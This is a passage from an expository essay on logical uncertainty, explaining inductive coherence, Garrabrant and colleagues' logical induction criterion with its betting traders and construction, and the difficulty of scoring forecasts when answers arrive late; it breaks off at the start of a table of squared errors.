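The sentences "This program halts within n steps", one for each n, form a chain to which the second condition applies. A program that halts within 100 steps also halts within 101, so each sentence implies the next. If the program halts at step 5,000, every sentence from the 5,000th onwards is a theorem, and the probabilities must approach 1. If it never halts, tracing its first n steps gives a disproof of the nth sentence in the theory, and the probabilities must approach 0.

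A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and halts if it finds one, will run forever because Peano arithmetic is consistent. P_n("it halts within n steps") must therefore approach 0. But "it halts" is independent of Peano arithmetic, and its probability may settle on 1/2. A reader of Garrabrant's first definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* worried that uniform coherence would force belief in every true sentence. Another comment pointed out that the probability of the nth instance can approach 1 while the probability of the general claim stays below 1.

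In both halting examples, the first and third conditions determine the limit. The second condition matters when the sentences are independent. Suppose two reasoners meet all three conditions, but their probabilities for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settle on 0.3 and 0.7. A third reasoner copies one of them on odd days and the other on even days. It meets the first and third conditions, since both of the others do, but its probability never settles. The second condition rules out this third reasoner, because a sentence repeated forever is a chain in which each member implies the next.

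A chain can also contain infinitely many different independent sentences. Start with Peano arithmetic, add an axiom stating that it is consistent, add another stating that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. Let φ_n be "at least one of the first n theories is inconsistent". If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute any of these sentences. Each sentence implies the next, so P_n(φ_n) must still approach some value p.

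It follows that the probability of "the nth theory is the first inconsistent one" must approach 0. On day n, exactly one of these three sentences is true:

- At least one of the first n − 1 theories is inconsistent.
- The nth theory is the first inconsistent one.
- None of the first n theories is inconsistent.

The first probability approaches p and the last approaches 1 − p, so the middle one approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues give the general form of this argument, which works for any efficiently computable sequence of mutually exclusive sentences.

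### Coherence in the limit

Inductive coherence concerns the nth sentence on day n, but it also determines what happens to a single sentence over time. A program can easily print the same sentence φ every day, so φ, φ, φ, ... is an efficiently computable sequence. By the second condition, P_n(φ) approaches some value P_∞(φ). The laws of coherence then follow from constant triples:

- If φ is a theorem, (φ, ⊥, ⊥) gives P_∞(φ) = 1.
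- For any φ, (φ, not φ, ⊥) gives P_∞(φ) + P_∞(not φ) = 1. If the theory refutes φ, then "not φ" is a theorem with probability 1, so P_∞(φ) = 0.
- For any φ and ψ, exactly one of "φ and ψ", "φ and not ψ" and "not φ" is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. Since P_∞(not φ) = 1 − P_∞(φ), this gives P_∞(φ) = P_∞(φ and ψ) + P_∞(φ and not ψ).

Every inductively coherent reasoner is therefore coherent in the limit. The converse fails, because a reasoner that is coherent in the limit can take arbitrarily long over each sentence. For each sequence, an inductively coherent reasoner must be nearly right about φ_n on day n for every n after some day. That day can differ between sequences, and the conditions set no limit on how late it comes.

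### Plain proof search and a program that passes

Plain proof search fails this standard on sentences it could eventually decide. Take the Ack(n,n)th digit of π, and assume again that no short proof settles it. "The digit is even" and "the digit is odd" both get the default d, so 2d must be 1. "The digit is at most 2", "the digit is 3, 4 or 5" and "the digit is at least 6" also get d each, so 3d must be 1. No d satisfies both equations, and changing the default from day to day does not help, since it would have to approach both 1/2 and 1/3.

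The sentences "the nth theory is the first inconsistent one" require another default. They are independent, so plain proof search never decides them and their probability stays at d forever. For these sentences, d would have to be 0.

Some program meets all three conditions. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* proves this using the version of Demski's method that draws random programs. Garrabrant credits the proof mainly to Benja Fallenstein. The conditions limit the number of days but not the computation done on each day. In the 2016 version, the probability on day n is an average over all ways of choosing 2^n strings of 2^n bits. There are 2^64 ways, or about 18 billion billion, on day 3 and 2^256 on day 4.

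### Relations and frequencies

An inductively coherent reasoner can still give strange probabilities to the digits of π, such as 0.91 to "the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 9" and 0.01 to each of the other nine values. These add up to 1, as the third condition requires, and none of the conditions concerns how often 9s occur. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to give each possible value of a remote digit a probability of 1/10. They imagine a series of computations that output 1 on a tenth of their inputs, where no polynomial-time method has a lower average squared error than always answering 1/10. Their conditions don't require a reasoner to learn that answer.

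The generalized Benford test has the opposite gap. It fixes probabilities only for sentences in an irreducible pattern. Suppose that in some sequence of decidable sentences φ_1, φ_2, ..., the share of true ones keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, and no part of the sequence forms an irreducible pattern. The test fixes no probability for φ_n or "not φ_n", so a reasoner could give both 0.9 and still pass. Inductive coherence doesn't fix either probability, but it requires the two to add up to about 1.

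The test also does not constrain independent sentences, since every sentence in an irreducible pattern is decidable. In his post on random logical extensions, Garrabrant therefore saw no obvious conflict between learning frequencies and settling on coherent values for independent sentences. But a program cannot simply use the frequency learner for decidable sentences and a coherent method for the rest, because no program can determine which sentences are independent.

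MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) presented one method for respecting logical relations and another for learning frequencies, but none that did both. By then, besides the algorithm that passed the Benford test, there was one that learned frequencies by treating small computations as practice for predicting large ones. The methods for relations did not seem to help with frequencies, or vice versa.

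### The two questions from 2015

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant and colleagues had ended with two open questions about the sequence ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on:

1. Is there a program that passes the generalized Benford test and whose probabilities along this sequence approach some value P(ψ) for every sentence ψ?
2. Is there such a program for which the values P(ψ) are also coherent?

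In his first post on uniform coherence, Garrabrant asked for a uniformly coherent program that also passes the generalized test. In the 2016 conference version of the Benford paper, Garrabrant and colleagues still said the main drawback of their approach was that it did not try to satisfy the probability laws in the limit.

*Logical Induction*, published later in 2016, introduced logical inductors, which combine the two kinds of good behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for each sentence converges, that the limiting probabilities are coherent, and that the inductor learns the frequency of truth in pseudorandom sequences. They also prove that it is inductively coherent, so its probabilities converge along the sequence of double negations too. The sentence "ψ with 2n negations in front" is equivalent to ψ, so its probability on day n must be close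 to P_n(ψ), which approaches P_∞(ψ).

This answers in substance the questions Garrabrant and colleagues asked in 2015, but not in their exact form. The generalized test limits the reasoner's running time, whereas the theorem that logical inductors exist shows only that their probabilities are computable.

The definitions of randomness also differ. The tests for an irreducible pattern, in the 2015 sense, may take T(N) steps, which can be far more than polynomial time, but they cannot use the reasoner's probabilities. The tests for a pseudorandom sequence, in the 2016 sense, must run in polynomial time but may use those probabilities, which may come from a computation much longer than T(N) and may reveal a pattern that no 2015 test could detect. The generalized Benford test would still require the overall frequency p for such a sequence, but the theorem about logical inductors would not apply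 to it, and p might no longer be the best answer.

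## What if no efficient betting strategy can beat the probabilities?

A logical inductor is defined by one condition on betting. If its probabilities are used as prices, no strategy that a program can write down in polynomial time can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. The classical Dutch book argument required omniscience because its bookie could know any theorem. The new condition limits what the bettor can work out, and it counts the bettor as winning only if the profit is unlimited, not merely guaranteed.

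### Prices and plausible worlds

On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) for every sentence φ. Traders can buy or sell whole or fractional shares in φ at that price. Each share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Some program must compute the prices, but there is no limit on how long it takes.

A deductive process releases a finite number of theorems each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, on day n it releases every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Simply searching through proofs produces the same list.

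The released theorems determine what a trader's shares could be worth. A world here is any assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem released so far true. Many plausible worlds are logically impossible, because the deductive process has not yet released the theorems that rule them out. Until the process settles a hard theorem, a share in it is worth $1 in some plausible worlds and nothing in others. Pettigrew's reasoner also considered impossible worlds, but Pettigrew did not say in detail what it takes to rule one out. Here, the deductive process rules out a world on the first day it releases a theorem that is false in that world.

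Since worlds only have to follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", the reasoner can start without any idea of what the sentences mean. It might learn from the process only that sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true and that sentence 8,517 is false.

### Traders

A trader is a strategy that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day. The amounts can depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones. A trader is efficient if a program can write its instructions for day n in time polynomial in n. The instructions are formulas that refer to the prices, so the program doesn't have to compute them.

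One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". It buys the cheaper one and sells an equal amount of the other, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. Suppose φ costs $0.40 and "not not φ" costs $0.55. The trader buys 0.15 of a share in φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 of a share in "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. The two holdings cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader gains 2.25 cents without needing an opinion about φ.

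The amount a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can only cause a tiny change in the trade. To see why, take the sentence χ, "my price today is below 50 cents". A standard construction lets a sentence refer to itself like this. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth $1; otherwise, χ is false and they are worthless.

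Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would win at least 50 cents whatever price the reasoner chose. A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change gradually from buying to selling in between. At 50 cents it neither buys nor sells, so the reasoner loses nothing by posting that price.

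A trader's bets must vary continuously with the prices, so traders in effect see prices with limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. They prove that a logical inductor's price for each day's sentence approaches 50 cents as the days go on. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

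### What counts as exploitation

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, minus $1 for each share it has sold in a sentence that is true. The value of the shares depends on the world, so on any day a trader has one plausible net worth for each plausible world. A trader exploits the reasoner if these net worths, over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

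The lower limit excludes gamblers who keep raising their stakes. Someone who doubles the bet after each loss recovers everything with the next win, even at fair prices, but the possible loss grows without bound, so this trader does not count as exploiting the reasoner, however much money it has made so far.

The definition also counts gains on sentences that nobody will ever settle. In the earlier example, a buyer paid $5 for shares in φ and ψ that were together worth at least $10. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", the buyer is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, and a buyer who could repeat this purchase forever would exploit the reasoner.

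A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a reasoner is called a logical inductor over the theory whose theorems the deductive process releases.

### Which bookies the criterion excludes

The classical bookie needed to know only one theorem that the reasoner did not. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the reasoner prices that claim at $0.10, and the deductive process releases the proof on day 1,000,000. An efficient trader can know the digit from the start, because it can be written into the trader's program. If the trader buys one share a day until the proof arrives, it ends up about $900,000 ahead. If the reasoner's price then goes to $1 quickly enough, the trader's total gain stays finite, so it has not exploited the reasoner.

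A trader needs an endless supply of wrongly priced sentences to gain without limit. Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" always sell for $0.10. A trader who knew every digit could gain without limit by buying a share whenever the sentence was true and selling one whenever it was false. The criterion excludes this trader unless there is a quick way to find the digits. The reasoner can therefore keep assigning a probability of 1/10 to such sentences about remote digits, which classical coherence does not allow.

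But the reasoner can't keep assigning an unfounded probability of 0.99 to "this digit is a 9" at one remote position after another, as Hacking's rule allowed, because a trader could keep selling at that price. The criterion requires the reasoner to know less than the classical standard does, but it limits guessing in the long run more than Hacking's rule does.

### How a trader exploits plain proof search

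On day n, plain proof search with d = 1/2 has not yet found a proof of the nth theorem in the earlier sequence, "D_n outputs 0", so the theorem's price is $0.50.

A trader buys one share in the first theorem on day 1 and waits. When the proof appears, the share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader then buys a share in the theorem whose number is that day's date, and waits again. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest proof of the nth theorem has 2^n characters:

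| Purchase | Theorem and day | Day of proof | Lowest plausible net worth while waiting | Net worth after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 | $1.50 | $2.50 |

Each purchase risks $0.50 to gain $0.50. The trader's plausible net worth never falls below −$0.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits plain proof search. The wait for the fifth proof already exceeds any physical timescale, but the definition of exploitation doesn't require the trader to make money at any particular speed.

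The trader must notice when a proof has appeared, but searching all proofs of up to n characters takes far more than polynomial time. Against plain proof search, it can look at the price, which rises to $1 on the day the search finds a theorem's proof. Against other reasoners, a trader can run the search slowly, spending n steps on day n on each stage of the deductive process that it checks. It then learns of every proof eventually, though late.

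Choosing a different default does not help. If the default is d, a trader gains 1 − d on each theorem it buys in this way and d on each equally hard refutable sentence it sells, and at least one of these gains is always positive.

### Theorems that nobody has had time to prove

The same trade shows that for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., a logical inductor's probability P_n(φ_n) must approach 1. If the sequence instead consists of sentences the theory refutes, P_n(φ_n) must approach 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction.

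Suppose P_n(φ_n) dropped below 0.9 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share of φ_n on one of those days, wait for the proof of φ_n, and buy again the next time the price was low. It would gain at least $0.10 each time and never have more than $1 at risk, so it would exploit the reasoner. The same argument works for any threshold below 1. The trader becomes continuous if it buys an increasing fraction of a share as the price falls from $0.95 to $0.90, and a whole share at $0.90 or less.

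Suppose a program prg takes a very long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The theory cannot prove this for all inputs at once, but it can prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for any particular n by tracing the run. These sentences are easy to write down, so the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth one on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however many more days the run would take.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced many formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could trust the next one before checking it.

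The result also extends what inductive coherence required for programs that never halt. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to such a program halting within f(n) steps, rather than only n, approaches 0 as n increases.

### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not apply to the sequence of sentences "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", because some of them are true and some are false. For such sequences, the criterion leads to probabilities that match the frequency of true sentences, as the Benford test required.

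Here, a test for patterns gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A weight of 1 selects the sentence, a weight of 0 leaves it out, and other weights count it in part. Like a trader's instructions, the test can depend continuously on the prices but must be quick to write down. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such test, the weighted share of true sentences approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(φ_n) then approaches p.

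For the digits, p is 1/10 if no test of this kind can predict them. Suppose that the price nevertheless fell below 6 cents infinitely often. A trader could then do the following:

1. It buys a full share at 6 cents or less, nothing at 8 cents or more, and a fraction in between.
2. It never holds more than one share in total whose value is still unsettled.
3. As old shares are settled, it buys new ones whenever the price is low again.

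The amounts this trader buys are a test of the permitted kind, so by the definition of pseudorandomness, about a tenth of its shares must pay out in the long run. It pays at most 8 cents for shares that are worth 10 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit. Its losses are limited because the unsettled shares can cost it at most $1 and an unlucky start lasts only finitely many days. If the price were too high infinitely often, a similar trader would profit by selling.

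If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, a logical inductor learns the right probability for each of "is a 7", "is not a 7" and "is even". No single default probability would be right for all three. Provability induction is the special case where the probability p is 1.

Some sequences look unpredictable but have no limiting frequency. Suppose the first sentence is "the Ack(1,1)th digit of π is even", the next 10 all state that the Ack(2,2)th digit is even, the next 100 all state that the Ack(3,3)th digit is even, and so on. After 1,111 sentences, the last 1,000 are either all true or all false, so the share of true sentences so far is at least 0.90 or at most 0.10. Later blocks can move the share from one of these ranges to the other.

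Anyone who can't predict the digits should still answer 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues get this answer by restricting the tests. Between day n and a later day by which the nth sentence can be decided, a test may give out only a limited total weight, so a thousand copies of one fact can't count as a thousand pieces of evidence. If the frequency is 1/2 under every restricted test, the logical inductor's probability for the nth sentence approaches 1/2. Its record will still look badly calibrated on many days, because it gives 1/2 to long runs of sentences that share a truth value.

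### Relations between sentences

The sentences "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2" need not be theorems, and the program's outputs need not look random. For example, prg might output 2 more often when another program, helper, outputs 17. Whatever probabilities the three sentences have on day n, their sum must approach 1 as n grows.

If the three prices add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share in each sentence. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1 and keep $0.20. If the prices add up to $0.90, it can buy one share in each and gain $0.10. In both cases, it waits to trade again until exactly one of the three is true in every plausible world. If the sum differed from $1 by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would therefore be unlimited.

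The theorem called affine coherence extends this to all linear relations between sentences. Think of a bundle containing a fixed amount of cash and several holdings, some of which may be negative:

A_n = c + a_1 φ_1 + ... + a_k φ_k.

The sentences and amounts in the bundle A_n can change from day to day, as long as a trader could specify them and the total size of the amounts stays below some limit. If A_n is worth at least b in every world consistent with the whole theory, then its price on day n can fall below b only by an amount that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced bundles and waiting for the deductive process to confirm their value. The same holds for upper limits, with selling in place of buying.

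The full theorem also relates today's price to the price at which the bundle will eventually settle. As n grows, the lowest prices of A_n on day n can be no lower than its lowest final prices, and the highest can be no higher than its highest final prices, apart from vanishing errors. Garrabrant and colleagues state this as

liminf W(A_n) ≤ liminf P_∞(A_n) ≤ liminf P_n(A_n),

where W(A_n) stands for the lowest value in any consistent world, and "liminf" for the level below which a sequence falls, by any fixed margin, only finitely often. A matching statement holds for upper limits. The intuition is that a bundle which is cheap today but bound to settle at a higher price is worth buying now and selling later.

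Suppose exactly three of seven sentences are true for each n, but nobody can tell which three. A logical inductor's seven probabilities on day n add up to nearly 3. If one later falls because the process refutes its sentence, others must rise. And if prg(n)=0 whenever helper(n) gives an error, the probability of "prg(n)=0" on day n can't stay noticeably below the probability of the error. Provability induction is the case of affine coherence where the bundle has one share. Affine coherence and coherence in the limit together imply inductive coherence.

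### Doubt that never disappears

A logical inductor's price for a single sentence φ converges to a value P_∞(φ). If the price kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least $0.20 per swing.

A logical inductor's limiting probability P_∞(φ) is less than 1 if the theory does not prove φ, and greater than 0 if the theory does not refute φ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. It means an independent sentence has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, though the inductor may still assign it probability 0 on a particular day.

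Suppose the theory does not refute φ, but the price of a share in φ sinks towards 0. A trader with $1 spends up to 50 cents on a share once the price is below 1/2, up to 25 cents on another once it is below 1/4, up to 12.5 cents on a third once it is below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Because the theory does not refute φ, some plausible world always makes φ true. Every share is worth $1 in that world, so the trader's plausible net worth has no upper limit.

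If φ is independent, this trader will never be paid, and it may even have lost its dollar in other plausible worlds. The argument works only because a trader counts as exploiting the market even if its gains are unlimited in just some plausible worlds. The definition is this wide to penalise a price near 0 for a sentence that nothing rules out. Someone who thinks a reasoner should fear only losses it will certainly suffer can reject this part of the definition, but would then need another reason to avoid extreme probabilities.

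Non-dogmatism also keeps the probability of the general claim about prg below 1, because the theory can't prove it. How low or high a price can settle depends on the sentence's complexity. If the shortest program that prints an unrefuted sentence has k bits, its limiting probability is at least C × 2^(−k), for some positive constant C that is the same for all sentences. (The programs must come from a list in which none is the beginning of another.)

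A separate theorem shows that, for an infinite list of axioms, a logical inductor's limiting probability that the first n are all true stays above the same positive number, however large n is. The axioms must be consistent, and a program must be able to list them. By comparison, a reasoner that started from pure logic and treated each axiom of set theory as an independent coin toss would give the first 10 axioms a joint probability of about 0.001, which would shrink to 0 as more axioms were added.

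### How to construct a logical inductor

A reasoner that meets the criterion must withstand infinitely many traders at once, so it is not obvious that one exists. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that meets it by combining all the traders into a single trader and setting prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

To set prices against a single trader whose formulas for today we know, we can start with any list of prices and adjust each one by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. We then cut the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

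The trader can't gain anything at those prices, which the rule leaves unchanged. If it bought φ for less than $1, the rule would raise the price. It can therefore buy only at $1 and, by the same reasoning, sell only at $0. Neither trade makes a profit in any world.

A trader might buy 10 × (0.5 − price) shares of the sentence χ, "my price today is below 50 cents". At a price of 0.3 it buys 2 shares, and the rule raises the price to 2.3, which is capped at 1. At a price of 1 it sells 5 shares, and the rule lowers the price to 0. The next adjustment moves the price back to 1, so repeating the rule doesn't lead to 0.5, the price it leaves unchanged. The program instead goes through all lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gains then stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1.

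To limit losses, the program makes a copy of each trader for every whole number b and gives that copy a budget of $b. It scales down the copy's trades where needed to keep its net worth from falling below −$b in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

To combine all efficient traders into one, a program can list every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. This list includes every efficient trader, even though no program can tell which other programs run in polynomial time. If a listed program doesn't produce valid instructions within its limit, it makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins on day k, and its copy with budget b receives a weight of 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can never lose more than the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

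Suppose that some efficient trader exploited these prices. Then one of its budgeted copies would exploit them too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 in total on the other copies, so its gains would also be unlimited. But the program sets prices that keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits them.

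The proof does not require any insight into mathematics, and the program has no built-in information about digits, halting or mutually exclusive outputs. For every such pattern, some trader on the list can profit from prices that miss it, so the program has to set prices that leave that trader with no profitable trades. This requires an enormous search each day. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the program for practical use, and they give no useful bound on how soon its probabilities become good.

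### One criterion, many consequences

Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 demands that people have placed on reasoners who are uncertain about logic. They designed their criterion to meet two of them: that a program can compute the probabilities, and that nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice. They show that ten others follow, including coherence in the limit, probabilities that match frequencies for unpredictable sentences, non-dogmatism, and a form of self-trust in which a logical inductor's probability today matches what it expects its probability to be on a given later day. They take these results as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic, and compare the case to classical probability theory, where many good properties also follow from immunity to Dutch books.

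The ten results are not fully independent. Provability induction follows from the theorem about pseudorandom frequencies, and also from affine coherence. Most of the proofs use the same method, turning a recognisable fault in the probabilities into a trading strategy that exploits it. For a reader who understands this method, another theorem of the same kind adds little new support.

The comparison with classical probability also counts against the argument. The classical standard has many attractive consequences too, but it requires certainty about every digit of π. So a rule can have many good consequences and still be wrong about some cases.

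Better evidence comes from the problem the criterion solved. Earlier algorithms had learned frequencies or respected logical relations, but none did both. The criterion turned out to imply both properties without mentioning either. These demands were also not chosen to suit the criterion, since Gaifman had asked for coherence in 1964 and Savage had raised the problem of remote digits in 1967.

A logical inductor fails to meet three of the 17 demands. It does not become certain of a general claim as it confirms the instances, it does not run efficiently, and it does not select which claims to reason about. It therefore leaves open Savage's question about when a computation is worth the time and effort. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well their approach handles old evidence, the problem that led Garber to the subject, and they accept that people may disagree about whether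 meeting a demand only in the limit counts as meeting it.

### Why polynomial time?

In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The construction needs only a way to list the traders. Limiting traders to about n² steps, for example, would yield a reasoner that is easier to compute but learns fewer patterns. They chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience. For example, the earlier argument that the pace of the questions makes little difference relies on it and would fail with a fixed limit of n² steps.

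The right probabilities still depend on how much computation the traders are allowed. For example, a sequence's nth truth value might take n³ steps to compute and look like a coin toss to anyone with only n² steps. The right probability is 1/2 if traders are limited to n² steps, but close to 0 or 1 if they can run any polynomial-time strategy, because a trader can then compute each answer and bet on it. So under this criterion, the evidence about a sentence isn't enough to determine its probability without a limit on the traders' computation.

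Polynomial time is also an imperfect measure of what is feasible. A trader that takes n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient, even though it needs 10^100 steps on day 10. A trader that takes 2^(n/1000) steps does not count as efficient, even though it needs only about 1,000 steps on day 10,000.

Traders must have some limit on their computing time, however. Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with unlimited computing time could find the price of χ_n by running the program that sets the reasoner's prices. If the price is below 50 cents, χ_n is true and the trader buys a share. If not, χ_n is false and it sells one. It gains at least 50 cents each time, and it can wait for the deductive process to settle each sentence before betting on the next. The continuity rule does not prevent this, because the trader works out the price in advance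 and its instruction is simply to buy or sell one share.

The same argument shows that no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time, because an efficient trader could then compute them too. A logical inductor must always use more computing time than the traders who test it. The criterion therefore describes a reasoner that can manage without knowing every theorem, but not one that can resist traders with as much computing time as it has.

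### Uses in 2026

Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical inductors to replace logically omniscient reasoners in theoretical work such as game theory. Levine (2026) suggests such a use in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians. He considers programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but against an unfamiliar program FairBot either finds a proof or does not, with no intermediate result.

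Levine proposes logical induction as a way to have a degree of confidence in the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues. He does not derive how programs that reason this way would play. The theorems about timely learning concern infinite sequences of sentences, so they fit a program that meets an endless series of opponents better than a single match, which involves only a few sentences.

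*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea of limited bettors to training language models. It cites logical induction as defining rational belief by resistance to polynomial-time traders, and proposes bounded Dutch books as both a definition of understanding and a training objective. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had earlier computed Dutch books against language models, but only to measure the models' incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* adds restricted classes of traders, an adversary that learns, and training experiments. Training ends after finitely many bets against particular opponents. A model that withstands them may have become more coherent, but it is not thereby a logical inductor, which must withstand every efficient trader forever.

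## How can a record of probabilities be scored when answers come late?

People usually judge a forecaster by waiting for the results and comparing them with the forecasts. One standard is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims given a probability of about 80% should be true. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of 60 people in a room, each of whom someone considers 70% to 80% likely to be married. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about 42 to 48 of the 60 are married.

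We can check probabilities for decidable sentences in the same way. The theory already settles whether each sentence is true, but finding out may take so long that the reasoner has given probabilities to millions of other sentences by then.

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, points out that a reasoner can improve its calibration record by giving lower probabilities to sentences it is sure of. This makes a good record easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner gives 80% to 100 conjectures and only 60 of them are true. If it also gives 80% to 100 sentences like "1+1=2", then 160 of the 200 sentences are true, which is exactly 80%. The reasoner is no better at judging conjectures than before, and its probabilities for simple arithmetic are now worse.

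A reasoner can also be well calibrated because it has overlooked a pattern. The claims in the earlier sequence alternate between "this digit of π is a 7" and "this digit is not a 7". If the digits have their expected frequencies, half of these claims are true, so a reasoner that answers 1/2 every time is perfectly calibrated but has missed the alternation.

### Bias on selected sentences

Unbiasedness is a stronger standard, because it applies to parts of the record as well as to the whole. A test for bias gives each sentence φ_i a weight w_i from 0 to 1, like the earlier tests for pseudorandomness. Write t_i for the truth value of φ_i, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The bias up to day n is

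[w_1(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + ... + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)] / (w_1 + ... + w_n).

If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the average probability of the selected sentences minus the share of them that are true.

The reasoner that faked its record has a bias of +0.2 on the conjectures and −0.2 on the arithmetic. These cancel out over the whole record, but not under weights that select only the conjectures. The person who always answers 1/2 has a bias of +0.4 on the claims that a digit is a 7 and −0.4 on the claims that it is not. Plain proof search with a default of 1/2 has the same bias of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on sentences like "this late digit of π is a 7", assuming that a tenth of them are true and that no short proof settles them.

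The weights need some restriction, because if they could select exactly the false sentences, every reasoner that had given those sentences positive probabilities would look biased. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same restriction as in the tests for pseudorandomness, allowing only weights that are quick to specify and vary continuously with the probabilities. Calibration is the special case where the weight depends only on whether P_i(φ_i) lies in some range, such as 0.79 to 0.81. The weight is 0 outside the range and rises gradually to 1 just inside it, which keeps it continuous.

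### Clusters that share a truth value

A reasoner that gives the right probabilities can still have a terrible record, as the earlier sequence about even digits of π shows. The sequence consists of clusters of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, and every sentence in the kth cluster states that the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even.

The 3rd digit of π after the decimal point is 1, the 7th is 6 and the 61st is 5, so the sentences in the first three clusters are false, true and false respectively. The share of true sentences is 0 after the first cluster, 0.91 after the second and 0.09 after the third. The fourth cluster depends on a digit that nobody can compute. After its 1,000 sentences, the share will be 0.91 if that digit is even and 0.01 if it is odd.

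A reasoner who can't predict the digits should answer 1/2 throughout. But the share of true sentences is seldom close to 1/2. When a cluster has the same truth value as the one before, the share stays near 0 or 1. When the truth value changes, the share crosses 1/2 early in the cluster and is between 0.4 and 0.6 for less than a tenth of the cluster's days. So on most days the reasoner has given 1/2 to a long list of sentences of which more than 60% or fewer than 40% are true.

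Garrabrant and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of checking conditional probabilities, which should be 1 for the other sentences in a cluster once one of them turns out to be true. They give two reasons. First, we usually want to know the probability of the sentence itself, not its probability given a particular set of answers to earlier sentences. Second, we can't reliably calculate the unconditional probability from the conditional ones, because the number of possible sets of answers doubles with each sentence. The 21st sentence has a conditional probability for each of more than a million sets of answers to the first 20. Even if each one were nearly right, the many small errors could add up to a large one.

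### The right forecast can have the worst score

Another kind of score adds up squared errors. The squared error of a probability q is (1 − q)² if the sentence is true and q² if it is false. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study whether one can identify a good forecaster from such totals when results arrive after longer and longer delays. They want to use the results of small computations to learn to predict the results of computations too large to run. For instance, a forecaster might watch many small physics simulations and then predict where a ball ends up in a large one.

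Their main example replaces the digits with fair coins. The forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and must make all their predictions about a coin before they see how it landed. Since they have no information about the coin, 1/2 is the best possible forecast. The competing forecasters include one who always answers 1 and one who always answers 0.

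The table shows the total squared errors if the coins match the first three clusters and the fourth comes up heads, which corresponds to true:

| Coins so far | Latest coin | Predictions so far | Always 1/2 | Always 1 | Always 0 |
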